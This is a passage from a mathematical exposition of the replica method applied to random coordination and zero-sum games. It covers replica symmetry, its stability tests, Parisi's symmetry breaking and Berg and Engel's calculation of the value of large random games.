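The mean of $Z^2$ thus depends on the difference between $\beta^2q^2/2$, the gain from similarity, and $I(q)$, the scarcity of similar pairs. The conjugate variable is the slope of $I$, the rate at which such pairs become scarcer as $q$ rises. At β = 1.5 the difference is largest at $q=\pm0.98$, where it equals 0.44, as in the earlier calculation.

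The delta-function method needs twice as many variables, but it also works when the overlaps are not squared. If groups of $k$ players shared each payoff, the average would produce $q_{ab}^k$ instead of $q_{ab}^2$, and the Gaussian identity would not apply directly for $k$ above 2. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas need both methods because their Gaussian fields produce a determinant that is a complicated function of the overlaps.

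The routes differ slightly in how they treat fluctuations of the overlap. In the delta-function route $q_{ab}$ is exactly the overlap, whereas $Q_{ab}$ includes the noise, whose variance of $1/(\beta^2N)$ has to be subtracted. Young subtracts it and notes that the corresponding term is missing from his earlier review with Kurt Binder.

### Where errors enter

Many mistakes in such calculations are mistakes of scale. *Analysis of Hopfield Model as Associative Memory* (2024) uses the criterion $\frac1{2\sqrt N}\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}s_is_j$, where the sum runs over all $i$ and $j$ and each $J_{ij}$ has variance 1. If $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are the same number, this is the present model, apart from a constant. If they are independent draws, the variance of $H$ is half as large, and the change that occurs here at $\beta=1$ moves to $\beta=\sqrt2$. The players' total payoff counts every pair twice, so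 it equals $2H$, where $H$ is the potential. Using the total payoff instead of the potential in the Boltzmann weight therefore doubles the players' precision.

The terms with $a=b$ are constant, since $s^2=1$, but they must be kept because they supply the $n\beta^2/4$ in the exponent, and hence all of the annealed result beyond $\log2$. The terms with $i=j$, which must be subtracted when completing the sum over pairs of players, contribute only $-n^2\beta^2/4$, which has no factor $N$ and is negligible in the limit. With mixed strategies, the terms with $a=b$ are no longer constant, because $\frac1N\sum_im_i^2$ depends on the players' strategies, and the diagonal overlaps become unknowns like the others.

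Errors in the factor in front of the integral are easy to make but rarely matter. The correct factor here is $(\beta^2N/2\pi)^{n(n-1)/4}$, which is $\sqrt{\beta^2N/2\pi}$ for each pair of copies. Morone and colleagues print $(2\pi\beta^2/N)^{n(n-1)/2}$, but their free energy is still correct because neither expression grows exponentially with $N$. Setting $n=1$, or taking two players and two copies as above, quickly reveals such errors.

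Taking $n$ between 0 and 1 also makes the number of pairs of copies, $n(n-1)/2$, negative. For whole-number $n$, the largest exponent dominates the integral, which means the lowest free energy. In the limit $n\to0$, however, the correct saddle point maximises the free energy over the overlaps, as Baldwin and Swingle explain. They add that mathematicians have confirmed the resulting free energy by independent means.

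The most serious difficulty is the order of the limits. The replica identity requires taking $n\to0$ at fixed $N$ and then $N\to\infty$, but the saddle point needs $N\to\infty$ first. In the invented games with rare, enormous numbers of equilibria, the mean of the $n$-th power was about $1+e^{(3n-1)N}$. Letting $n$ go to zero at fixed $N$ gives the right answer, which is close to 0. But if $N$ goes to infinity first, the growth rate at $n=1,2,3,\dots$ is $3n-1$, and continuing that formula to $n\to0$ and dividing by $n$ gives $(3n-1)/n$, which tends to minus infinity. Morone and colleagues admit that they exchange the limits "blindly", since the calculation is impossible in the proper order. Finding the best attainable potential adds a third limit, in β, and Bordelon, Shan and colleagues warn in *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* that replica calculations take all three in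 whatever order is convenient.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick obtained an impossible result at low temperature when they solved for the overlaps. According to *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023), they attributed it to the exchange of limits. But the physicist David Thouless, who refereed their paper, wrote in a November 1975 letter that Charbonneau quotes that the error probably came from assuming that all pairs of copies have the same overlap.

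## Replica symmetry: what it assumes, how it is tested and what replaces it

Thouless correctly traced the problem to the overlaps. Physicists cannot search all possible matrices $Q_{ab}$ as $n$ goes to zero, so they guess a form for the matrix in which $n$ appears as an ordinary variable. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, assumes the same overlap $q$ for every pair of different copies. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick made this guess.

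The replica-symmetric guess is natural because renumbering the copies leaves the exponent unchanged, but it can fail because a symmetric problem can have asymmetric solutions. For example, swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves $(x-y)^2$ unchanged, but its maxima on the unit square are at (0,1) and (1,0). A search restricted to points with $x=y$ would find only its minimum.

### One overlap for every pair

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of copies, so the quadratic term in the exponent becomes $-\beta^2n(n-1)q^2/4$. The Gaussian identity has already made the copies of a single player independent for given $z$, so the one-player sum is

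$$Z_1=e^{-n\beta^2q/2}\;\mathbb E_z\big[(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)^n\big].$$

For small $n$, $X^n\approx1+n\log X$, which makes $\log Z_1$ proportional to $n$. Every term in the exponent now has a factor $n$. Dividing by it and letting $n$ go to zero gives

$$\frac1N\mathbb E[\log Z]\to\frac{\beta^2}4(1-q)^2+\mathbb E_z\big[\log(2\cosh\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big].$$

To find $q$, set the derivative to zero. Integration by parts, $\mathbb E[z\,g(z)]=\mathbb E[g'(z)]$, simplifies the result to

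$$q=\mathbb E_z\big[\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big].$$

If the other players' average choices, leaving out player $i$'s influence on them, are $m_j$, the incentive they create for her is a sum of terms $J_{ij}m_j$ with variance $\frac1N\sum_jm_j^2=q$. Firmer choices by the others therefore create stronger incentives. A player with incentive $\sqrt q\,z$ chooses $\tanh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)$ on average, so her choice is firmer when her incentive is stronger. The equation requires the mean square of these averages to equal $q$.

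For β up to 1 the only solution is $q=0$, because $\tanh^2x$ is smaller than $x^2$, which makes the right-hand side less than $\beta^2q$ for any positive $q$. The formula then reduces to the annealed result. Above β = 1 there is a second solution, with $q\approx\beta-1$ near β = 1. At β = 2 this solution is $q=0.530$ and gives $-F/N=0.792$, whereas $q=0$ gives 0.847. The correct saddle point maximises $F$ as $n\to0$, so the positive solution is the right one.

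| β | $q$ | $-F/N$ | Entropy per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.943 | 0.443 |
| 1.5 | 0.353 | 0.826 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.792 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.777 | −0.044 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.798 | −0.159 |

At β = 1.5, the calculation with two copies gave an overlap of 0.98, which is the value for rare games. Assuming replica symmetry, the value for typical games is only 0.353. However, the last two rows of the table cannot be right.

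### What the assumption says about a game

Replica symmetry is the claim that, in a large game, any two outcomes of the same game observed far enough apart in time to be independent are equally alike. The overlap, which measures this similarity, may be $q$ or $-q$ in the coordination game, because reversing every choice there changes nothing. According to *TASI lectures on complex structures* (2011), replica symmetry amounts to assuming that there is at most one pure state and its mirror image, where pure states are the separate clusters into which the likely outcomes may fall.

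In a three-player game where every pair gains 1 by agreeing and loses 1 by differing, there are two best outcomes, all +1 and all −1, so any two best outcomes have overlap 1 or −1. If players 2 and 3 instead gain 1 by differing and lose 1 by agreeing, no outcome satisfies all three pairs. Six of the eight outcomes are then tied for best, each satisfying two pairs. Two independent draws from these six have an overlap of ±1 with probability 1/3 and ±1/3 otherwise. This variation does not by itself break replica symmetry, because overlaps always vary in small games. Replica symmetry breaking requires the variation to survive as $N$ grows.

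Replica symmetry should hold if a blend of two options is always at least as good as the average of the two. Such a problem is convex, and its good options form one connected region. When there is a single optimum, all copies concentrate near it at large β, so every pair of copies is equally similar. In a zero-sum game, a mixture of two strategies that each guarantee a payoff of ν also guarantees ν, which makes replica symmetry plausible there. This argument does not apply to the coordination game. Moving halfway from one good convention to another may require half the players to switch, and the outcomes along the way can be much worse than either convention. Baldwin and Swingle point out that if the good outcomes fall into several distant clusters, some copies share a cluster while others do not, so the overlaps differ.

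### The entropy test

Entropy cannot be negative when the outcomes are discrete, because no probability exceeds 1. The replica-symmetric entropy per player is

$$\mathbb E_z[\text{entropy of one player's choice}]-\frac{\beta^2}4(1-q)^2 .$$

The first term is never negative. The second corrects for the dependence between players, and *Computing the number of metastable states in infinite-range models* identifies it as the source of the trouble. As β grows, each player's choice becomes certain and the first term vanishes. Only players with incentives of order $1/\beta$ still waver, and counting them gives $\beta(1-q)\to\sqrt{2/\pi}$. What remains is

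$$-\frac14\cdot\frac2\pi=-\frac1{2\pi}\approx-0.159 .$$

The free energy is wrong in the same region. The true $-F/N$ never increases with β, but the formula's value rises from 0.777 at β = 5 to 0.798 as β → ∞. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the negative entropy themselves, and *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* recounts that their computer simulations departed from the theory at the temperatures where the entropy was negative.

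When choices are continuous, a negative entropy does not rule out replica symmetry, because the entropy is then the logarithm of a volume, which is negative for any small enough region. De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, could still apply the entropy test to Nash equilibria because the equilibria they studied are in pure strategies. The test ruled out replica symmetry for those equilibria.

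The formula can be wrong even when it gives a positive entropy. For the coordination game at β = 2, it gives an entropy of 0.147 and is still wrong.

### The de Almeida-Thouless test

In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and Thouless asked whether the symmetric solution survives if the overlaps may differ slightly. Replace each $q$ by $q+\delta_{ab}$, where the deviations of each copy add up to zero, so that no copy is special. To second order the exponent per player changes by

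$$-\frac{\beta^2}2\Big[1-\beta^2(1-2q+r)\Big]\sum_{a<b}\delta_{ab}^2,\qquad r=\mathbb E_z\big[\tanh^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big].$$

The 1 in $1-2q+r$ comes from each pair's effect on itself, the $-2q$ from pairs that share one copy, and the $r$ from pairs that share none. Morone and colleagues work out the other kinds of deviation too and find that this kind, called the replicon, becomes unstable first. Since $1-2\tanh^2x+\tanh^4x=\operatorname{sech}^4x$, the symmetric solution is stable if

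$$\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\big[\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z)\big]\le1 .$$

This number also measures how a disturbance spreads through the population. If everyone's incentives change by small random amounts, player $j$'s average choice shifts by $\beta(1-m_j^2)$ times the change in her incentive, and the shift reaches player $i$ multiplied by $J_{ij}$. Because the $J_{ij}$ have random signs, the mean squares of these contributions add. The variance of the $J_{ij}$ is $1/N$, so each round multiplies the mean square disturbance by the average of $\beta^2(1-m_j^2)^2$, which is the left-hand side of the condition. Disturbances die out when this average is below 1, but above 1 they grow until the population has rearranged itself, which is hard to reconcile with a single cluster of good outcomes.

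For β ≤ 1, $q=0$ and the number is $\beta^2$. It is 1.14 at β = 1.5, 1.36 at β = 2 and 2.90 at β = 5. The symmetric solution is unstable at every β above 1, well before its entropy turns negative.

A common bias $h$ towards +1 makes the players less dependent on each other. The two equations become

$$q=\mathbb E_z\big[\tanh^2\beta(\sqrt q\,z+h)\big],\qquad \beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\big[\operatorname{sech}^4\beta(\sqrt q\,z+h)\big]\le1,$$

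and the second holds with equality on a curve in the plane of β and $h$, the de Almeida-Thouless line. For large β the condition is roughly $1/\beta\ge0.53\,e^{-h^2/2}$. With $h=2$ replica symmetry is stable up to β of about 14, but for perfectly rational players no finite bias is strong enough.

The test only checks small deviations from the symmetric matrix, so a very different matrix could in principle give a better saddle point even when the symmetric one is stable. This does not happen in the coordination game. Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that replica symmetry fails wherever the number exceeds 1, and Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that with a positive bias the replica-symmetric free energy is correct wherever it is at most 1. But Lopatto also cites counterexamples to a generalised version of the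 test, in models that correspond to games where groups of several sizes share payoffs. In a new game, passing the test is therefore good evidence that replica symmetry holds, but it does not prove it.

### Sorting the copies into groups

The instability shows that the overlaps must differ but does not determine how. *Criticality and Energy Landscapes in Spin Glasses* (2016) describes a period when physicists doubted replica symmetry but had no satisfactory way to break it. Parisi found one at the end of the 1970s.

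His first step divides the $n$ copies into groups of $m$. Two copies have overlap $q_1$ if they are in the same group and a smaller overlap $q_0$ if they are not. With six copies in two groups of three, the overlap matrix is six-by-six, with two three-by-three blocks along its diagonal. The off-diagonal entries within each block are $q_1$, and the entries outside the blocks are $q_0$. Charbonneau motivates this pattern by listing the copies according to the cluster of outcomes they land in.

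As $n$ goes to zero, $m$ cannot remain a whole number, but it acquires a meaning. Each copy shares its group with $m-1$ of the $n-1$ other copies, and this fraction tends to $1-m$. So $1-m$ is the probability that two independently observed outcomes have the high overlap, and $m$ lies between 0 and 1. The free energy becomes

$$-\frac FN=\frac\beta4\big[1-2q_1+(1-m)q_1^2+mq_0^2\big]+\frac1{\beta m}\,\mathbb E_z\log\mathbb E_y\Big[\big(2\cosh\beta(\sqrt{q_0}\,z+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,y)\big)^m\Big].$$

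A player's incentive now has a part with $z$, which is the same in all clusters, and a part with $y$, which changes from one cluster to the next. The formula averages the logarithm over $z$, as in a quenched average. Its average over $y$ ranges from quenched ($m\to0$) to annealed ($m=1$). Setting $q_0=q_1$ restores replica symmetry.

The correct $q_0$, $q_1$ and $m$ minimise this expression. The result is much better, but the entropy is still slightly negative. The remedy is to divide each group into subgroups with a higher overlap, then divide those, and so on. Parisi (1980) computed a sequence of such approximations, which give the following values for perfectly rational players.

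| Overlaps | Best potential per player | Entropy per player |
|---|---|---|
| One value (replica symmetry) | 0.798 | −0.159 |
| Two values (one-step breaking) | 0.765 | −0.01 |
| Three values (two-step breaking) | 0.764 | −0.004 |
| Unlimited number (full breaking) | 0.763 | 0 |

Replica symmetry thus overstates the best attainable potential by about 4.5 per cent, and one step of replica symmetry breaking removes nearly all of this error. One step is therefore usually enough to estimate the value, but not to describe the structure of the good outcomes, because each further step adds a new level of similarity among them.

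With unlimited steps, a function $m(q)$ replaces the list of overlaps and group sizes. It gives the probability that two outcomes have an overlap of at most $q$, when a slight bias excludes the mirror images. Parisi's free energy is

$$-\frac FN=\min_{m(q)}\Big\{\frac1\beta f(0,0)-\frac\beta4\Big(1-\int q^2\,dm(q)\Big)\Big\},$$

where $f(q,z)$ starts as $\log(2\cosh\beta z)$ at $q=1$ and evolves down to $q=0$ by

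$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}=-\frac12\Big[\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial z^2}+m(q)\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The equation carries out the nested averages of the one-step formula in infinitely many small stages, each adding a little more of the player's random incentive. Mathematicians have since proved the formula.

Whether the coordination game needs infinitely many levels remained open for much longer. *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proved that it does for β just above 1. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved it for every β above 1 when there is no bias. The minimising $m(q)$ rises throughout an interval from 0 to some $q_\beta$ and then jumps to 1. The jump is always larger than 0.41, and Crisanti and Rizzo calculated that it is about 0.45 for very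 large β. If $m(q)$ is the distribution of overlaps, as physicists predict, then at such β two independent observers find the population in the same cluster a little less than half the time, on average over games.

### What broken symmetry means for the players

In the coordination game, a cluster of good outcomes is a convention in which nearly every player has a settled choice and the choices fit together about as well as the payoffs allow. Broken replica symmetry means that a typical game has many conventions of almost equal quality that differ in the choices of a sizeable fraction of the players. Parisi's nested groups arrange these conventions like a family tree. If two conventions have overlap 0.8 and a third has overlap 0.3 with one of them, it also has overlap 0.3 with the other.

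There are far fewer of these conventions than Nash equilibria. Alan Bray and Michael Moore calculated in 1980 that the game has about $e^{0.2N}$ equilibria in pure strategies, or hundreds of millions with 100 players. Most are well below the optimum. Garnier-Brun and colleagues quote a typical reward of 1.01 per player, compared with 1.526 at the optimum. Their rewards count every pair twice, so the corresponding potentials per player are about 0.51 and 0.763. Replica symmetry breaking concerns the small minority of equilibria with potential near the maximum, since only these contribute appreciably to $Z$ at large β.

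A population that revises its choices by the logit rule cannot move freely between conventions, because many players have to switch and those who switch early lose by it. Morone and colleagues infer that the barriers between clusters grow without limit as $N$ grows. Over any realistic period, a large population therefore stays near whichever convention its history led it to.

An outside planner would also struggle to find the best convention, because no known method finds the exact optimum of every such game without a search that grows exponentially with $N$. But in 2018 Andrea Montanari devised an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time proportional to $N^2$, provided the distribution of overlaps has no gaps. Lopatto's theorem now establishes this condition.

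A planner who has found a good convention may not be able to keep it, because small changes in the payoffs $J_{ij}$ can reorder the candidate conventions, whose potentials differ by much less than such changes can shift them. By analogy with results on the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, Garnier-Brun and colleagues conjecture that if every payoff changes by a small fraction ε, the individual rewards before and after become nearly unrelated once $N$ is well above $\varepsilon^{-3}$, which means well over a thousand players for changes of 10 per cent. The total payoff hardly changes, because it is self-averaging, so an economist could predict how well the population as a whole can do but not which players will do well.

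## Zero-sum games between perfectly rational players

Replica symmetry is more plausible in zero-sum games than in the coordination game, because any mixture of two good strategies in a zero-sum game is also good. In 1998 Berg and Engel used the replica method to calculate the value of a large random zero-sum game and the number of pure strategies that rational players use in it. Mathematicians have since proved much of their result for games in which the two players have equal or nearly equal numbers of strategies.

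### Measuring the strategies that guarantee a payoff

Let the minimiser choose among $N$ rows and the maximiser among $M$ columns, so that $\gamma=N/M$. The entry $c_{ij}$ is what the minimiser pays. The entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/M$, and the maximiser's probabilities $y_1,\dots,y_M$ add up to $M$ instead of 1. Her strategy guarantees a payoff of ν if

$$\sum_j c_{ij}y_j\ge\nu\qquad\text{for every row } i .$$

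As in the two-by-two example, the partition function $Z(\nu)$ is the fraction of her mixed strategies that pass these $N$ tests. In a large game this fraction is exponentially small in $M$, so the useful quantity is the entropy $\frac1M\log Z(\nu)$. The entropy falls as $\nu$ rises and goes to minus infinity as $\nu$ approaches the value of the game.

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ is the fraction of lists of $n$ strategies $y^1,\dots,y^n$ in which every strategy passes every test. Against a given row, these strategies earn $\lambda^a=\sum_jc_{ij}y^a_j$. The $n$ payoffs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

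$$\mathbb E[\lambda^a\lambda^b]=\frac1M\sum_jy^a_jy^b_j=q_{ab}.$$

Averaging over the payoffs introduces the overlaps $q_{ab}$. Because the rows are independent, the probability of passing all the tests is the $N$-th power of the probability that $n$ Gaussian variables with covariance $q_{ab}$ all exceed ν.

Under the assumption of replica symmetry, every strategy has self-overlap $q_1$ and every pair of different strategies has overlap $q_0$. The payoffs against a row are then $\lambda^a=\sqrt{q_0}\,s+\sqrt v\,t_a$, where $v=q_1-q_0$, all copies share $s$, and each has its own $t_a$. Given $s$, each copy independently satisfies $\lambda^a\ge\nu$ with probability $\Phi\big((\sqrt{q_0}s-\nu)/\sqrt v\big)$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. As $n$ goes to zero, each row contributes the average of the logarithm of this probability.

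The rest of the calculation measures how many strategies have the overlaps $q_1$ and $q_0$. Berg and Engel fix the overlaps with delta functions, the alternative route described for the coordination game. The conjugate variables leave a term in $(\sum_ay_j^a)^2$ for each column $j$, and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation separates the copies by means of a Gaussian field $r$. The probability $y$ on a single column then has the weight

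$$e^{-\hat wy^2/2+(\mu+\sqrt{\hat q}\,r)y},\qquad y\ge0,$$

where $\hat w$ and $\hat q$ come from the conjugate variables and μ keeps the total at $M$. Together the two parts give

$$\frac1M\mathbb E[\log Z]\to\operatorname{extr}\Big\{\tfrac12q_1(\hat w-\hat q)+\tfrac12q_0\hat q-\mu-1+\gamma\,\mathbb E_s\log\Phi\Big(\frac{\sqrt{q_0}s-\nu}{\sqrt v}\Big)+\mathbb E_r\log\int_0^\infty e^{-\hat wy^2/2+(\mu+\sqrt{\hat q}r)y}dy\Big\},$$

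where "extr" means the stationary value over $q_1$, $q_0$, $\hat w$, $\hat q$ and μ. The −1 comes from dividing by the volume of all mixed strategies.

The formula gives the correct entropy, 0, when ν is far below zero and every strategy qualifies. The stationary point is then $\hat w=\hat q=0$ and $\mu=-1$. The weight $y$ on each column has density $e^{-y}$, so a random strategy has self-overlap 2, and two random strategies have overlap 1. As ν increases, fewer strategies qualify, and those that remain become more alike. At the value of the game only one strategy is left, so $q_0=q_1$ and $v=0$.

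Because the set of qualifying strategies is convex, a single value of $q_0$ is plausible for every ν up to the value of the game. If the qualifying strategies fell into two separate clusters of equal volume, the midpoint between any two strategies from different clusters would also qualify. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, these midpoints occupy at least as much volume as either cluster. The space between the clusters would then be as full as the clusters themselves, so they would not be separate. Berg and Engel justify replica symmetry by convexity, and add that the symmetric solution is stable against small deviations for every ν below the value.

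### Solving for the value

Close to the value, $v$ is small, and the weight on each column has a sharp peak. The variables $\hat w$ and μ grow like $1/v$ and $\hat q$ grows like $1/v^2$, so let $W=v\hat w$, $e=v\mu$ and $G=v^2\hat q$. Write $q$ for the common value of the overlaps and $(u)_+$ for $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The entropy is then $f/v$ plus smaller terms, with

$$f=\tfrac12qW-\tfrac12G-e-\tfrac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_s\big[(\nu-\sqrt q\,s)_+^2\big]+\tfrac1{2W}\mathbb E_r\big[(e+\sqrt G\,r)_+^2\big].$$

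The peak lies at $y=(e+\sqrt G\,r)_+/W$. Write $\alpha_y=e/\sqrt G$ and $\alpha_x=\nu/\sqrt q$. The derivatives of $f$ give four conditions:

- with respect to $e$: the mean of $y$ is 1;
- with respect to $W$: the mean of $y^2$ is $q$;
- with respect to $G$: $W=\Phi(\alpha_y)$, which is the fraction of columns with positive probability;
- with respect to $q$: $W=\gamma\,\Phi(\alpha_x)$.

Since $v$ is a variable too, $f$ itself must vanish. The first three conditions imply $qW=e+G$, and putting this into $f=0$ gives $G=\gamma\,\mathbb E_s[(\nu-\sqrt q\,s)_+^2]$. To write the result compactly, define for a standard Gaussian $r$

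$$A(\alpha)=\mathbb E[(r+\alpha)_+],\qquad B(\alpha)=\mathbb E[(r+\alpha)_+^2]=\Phi(\alpha)+\alpha A(\alpha),\qquad q(\alpha)=\frac{B(\alpha)}{A(\alpha)^2}.$$

Then $G=\gamma qB(\alpha_x)$ and $e=qW-G=-\gamma q\,\alpha_xA(\alpha_x)$. Dividing $e$ by $\sqrt G$ leaves two equations for two unknowns:

$$\Phi(\alpha_y)=\gamma\,\Phi(\alpha_x),\qquad \sqrt\gamma\;\alpha_x\sqrt{q_y}=-\alpha_y\sqrt{q_x},$$

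where $q_y=q(\alpha_y)$ is the maximiser's self-overlap and $q_x=q(\alpha_x)$ is the minimiser's. Ichikawa reaches the same pair of equations as the error-free limit of a model of imperfect players, and adds that each player's probabilities follow a truncated Gaussian law, $(r+\alpha)_+/A(\alpha)$ with that player's α.

To return to ordinary units, in which the payoffs have variance 1 and the probabilities add up to 1, divide ν by $\sqrt M$:

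$$\text{value}=\alpha_x\sqrt{\frac{q_y}{M}}=-\alpha_y\sqrt{\frac{q_x}{N}} .$$

In Ichikawa's formula for the value of the game, the two exponents of γ appear to be swapped, apparently because the appendix drops a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ from one term and $1/\sqrt\gamma$ from another. The swap does not affect the slope at γ = 1, but it makes the magnitude of the value 6 per cent too large at γ = 2.

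When γ = 1, the solution is $\alpha_x=\alpha_y=0$, so the value is zero and each player uses half of the pure strategies. Since $A(0)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $B(0)=\frac12$, the self-overlap is π. It would be 2 if a player spread her probability evenly over half of the strategies, and it is larger because she uses them unevenly. In a 200 by 200 game, each player uses about 100 strategies, but the sum of her squared probabilities is the same as for an even spread over $200/\pi\approx64$ strategies.

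### Why half the strategies go unused

In any equilibrium, the pure strategies a player uses all earn the same payoff against her opponent's optimal mixed strategy, and she doesn't use those that earn less. In a zero-sum game, this payoff is the value of the game.

Game theorists also discard dominated strategies, those for which some other strategy, pure or mixed, does at least as well against every reply. A strategy can go unused without being dominated. Take the zero-sum table from the beginning, where the row player receives 2 or −1 from row 1 and −1 or 1 from row 2, and add a third row with payoffs −2 and 1.5. The third row is not dominated, because no mixture of the first two earns as much as 1.5 against column 2. But the column player's optimal mixture puts probability 2/5 on column 1, and against it the third row earns only 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the other two, so the row player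 does not use it and the value stays at 1/5. The third row would become worth playing if the column player chose column 2 often enough.

Berg and Engel argue that essentially all unused strategies in a large random game are undominated. With payoffs of variance 1, a pure strategy earns an amount of order 1 against each reply, while a mixture spread over many strategies earns only about $1/\sqrt N$ because its gains and losses mostly cancel. To dominate the pure strategy, such a mixture would have to match it against every reply, including the roughly half where the pure strategy normally does well. This is possible only if nearly all the pure strategy's payoffs are unfavourable, which has a chance of roughly $2^{-200}$ when there are 200 possible replies. Deleting dominated strategies therefore barely simplifies a large random game, though it often simplifies small games a great deal.

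The first of the two equations, $\Phi(\alpha_y)=\gamma\Phi(\alpha_x)$, means that both players use the same number of pure strategies, even if one has many more to choose from. Cosson and Massoulié explain that, for Gaussian payoffs, this also holds exactly in finite games with probability one. Suppose the maximiser uses $k$ columns and the minimiser uses $l$ rows. Each of the $l$ rows must give exactly the value of the game against the maximiser's mixture, and her probabilities must add up to 1. This gives $l+1$ equations in $k+1$ unknowns, namely her $k$ probabilities and the value. With random payoffs, they have a solution only if $l$ is at most $k$. The same argument for the minimiser shows $k$ is at most $l$.

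### A game with 400 rows and 200 columns

Let the minimiser have 400 strategies and the maximiser 200, with standard normal payoffs. At γ = 2 the two equations give $\alpha_x\approx-0.438$ and $\alpha_y\approx0.417$. The minimiser uses a fraction $\Phi(-0.438)\approx0.331$ of the rows, and the maximiser uses $\Phi(0.417)\approx0.662$ of the columns, which is about 132 strategies each. The self-overlaps are $q_x\approx4.97$ and $q_y\approx2.26$, so the value is

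$$-0.438\sqrt{\frac{2.26}{200}}\approx-0.047,\qquad\text{or equally}\qquad-0.417\sqrt{\frac{4.97}{400}}\approx-0.047 .$$

The minimising row player therefore gains about 0.047 per round, although the average entry in the table is zero. Choosing well matters more than having more options. If she picked each of the 400 rows with equal probability, a maximiser who knew this would choose the column with the highest average, and she would lose about 0.14 per round.

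The next table keeps the maximiser at 200 strategies and gives the minimiser more and more.

| Minimiser's strategies | Value | Strategies each player uses | Share of minimiser's | Share of maximiser's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | −0.017 | 111 | 44% | 56% |
| 400 | −0.047 | 132 | 33% | 66% |
| 800 | −0.082 | 157 | 20% | 78% |

The maximiser uses a larger share of her columns as her position gets worse. Berg and Engel explain that when the value of the game is lower, fewer of her strategies earn less than that value against the minimiser's mixture, so fewer drop out. Meanwhile, the minimiser uses a smaller share of her own strategies. In the 400 by 200 game, the minimiser's probabilities are also more uneven than the maximiser's. Her 132 strategies have the same sum of squared probabilities as an even spread over about 80, compared with about 89 for the maximiser.

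### Computer checks and correlated payoffs

Berg and Engel tested the theory on games in which the maximiser had 200 strategies. They found the optimal strategies with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and averaged over 200 random matrices. The value and the share of strategies in use agreed very well with the theory over a range of γ. Payoffs of plus or minus a fixed amount gave virtually identical results. Ichikawa repeated the comparison, also with 200 strategies for the maximiser but only ten random seeds for each γ, and found that the self-overlaps agreed with the theory too. These tests support the predicted averages for games of this size, but give little information about how far a single game deviates from them.

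In practice, some strategies are better than others against almost any reply. Berg and Engel model this in square games of size $N$ by giving the payoffs that one strategy earns against different replies a correlation of $c/N$. Even this small correlation changes the variance of a strategy's average payoff over all replies from $1/N$ to about $(1+c)/N$, which doubles it at $c=1$.

If both players' strategies have such correlations, with the same $c$, the value stays at zero by symmetry. For positive $c$ both players concentrate on their better strategies and use fewer of them. The variance of the field $r$ in the replica calculation is then proportional to $q+c$ instead of $q$, and the threshold α, which is the same for both players, satisfies

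$$c=-\frac{\alpha}{A(\alpha)} .$$

At $c=1$ the solution is $\alpha\approx-0.28$, so each player uses about 39 per cent of the strategies. As $c$ approaches −1, all strategies have nearly the same average payoff, playing them with equal probability becomes optimal, and the share of strategies used approaches 100 per cent.

The maximiser gains if only her strategies differ in quality in this way. At $c=1$ the value of the game is about $0.33/\sqrt N$ with payoffs of variance 1, and both players use about 44 per cent of their strategies. When $c$ is negative, her strategies are more alike than they would be with independent payoffs, so she has less variation to choose from and the value falls below zero.

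### Who wins, and how often

Some facts about random zero-sum games were known long before the replica calculation. Cover (1966), in *The Probability that a Random Game is Unfair*, found the exact probability that the value is positive. The maximiser can guarantee a positive payoff if some vector $y$ satisfies $N+M$ inequalities, which are $\sum_jc_{ij}y_j>0$ for each row and $y_j>0$ for each column. If the payoffs are independent and their distributions are continuous and symmetric about zero, reversing all the signs in a row or a column gives an equally likely game. Each such reversal amounts to turning one of the inequalities around, so all $2^{N+M}$ ways of directing them are equally likely. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had counted how many of these ways leave a solution. Cover's result follows on dividing that count by $2^{N+M}$:

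$$P(\text{value}>0)=\frac1{2^{N+M-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\binom{N+M-1}{k}.$$

This is the probability of at most $M-1$ heads in $N+M-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly 1/2 for square games of any size. For the 400 by 200 game it is about $10^{-16}$, so the minimiser is practically certain to have the advantage. With 110 strategies for the maximiser and 100 for the minimiser, the maximiser has the advantage in about three games out of four.

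*Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (Prüser, Kondor and Engel, 2021) connects Cover's counting with replica calculations. In high dimensions, random inequalities of this kind almost always have a common solution if there are fewer than two per dimension, and almost never if there are more. A game has $N+M$ inequalities in $M$ dimensions, which is $1+\gamma$ per dimension, so the value changes sign at $\gamma = 1$. Cover's formula holds for games of every size, but it gives only the sign of the value, and Prüser and colleagues know of no extension to thresholds other than zero. The replica method works for any threshold $\nu$, but only in the large-game limit.

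Near γ = 1 the two replica equations are easy to solve. Let $\gamma=1+\varepsilon$ with small ε. To first order the second equation becomes $\alpha_x=-\alpha_y$, and the first becomes $\alpha_y-\alpha_x=\varepsilon\sqrt{\pi/2}$, because the normal density at zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Hence

$$\alpha_x\approx-\sqrt{\frac\pi8}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \text{value}\approx\alpha_x\sqrt{\frac\pi M}\approx-\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt2}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt M}.$$

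Now give the minimiser $n$ strategies and the maximiser slightly more, $m=n+\lambda\sqrt n$. Then $\varepsilon\approx-\lambda/\sqrt n$ and the value is about

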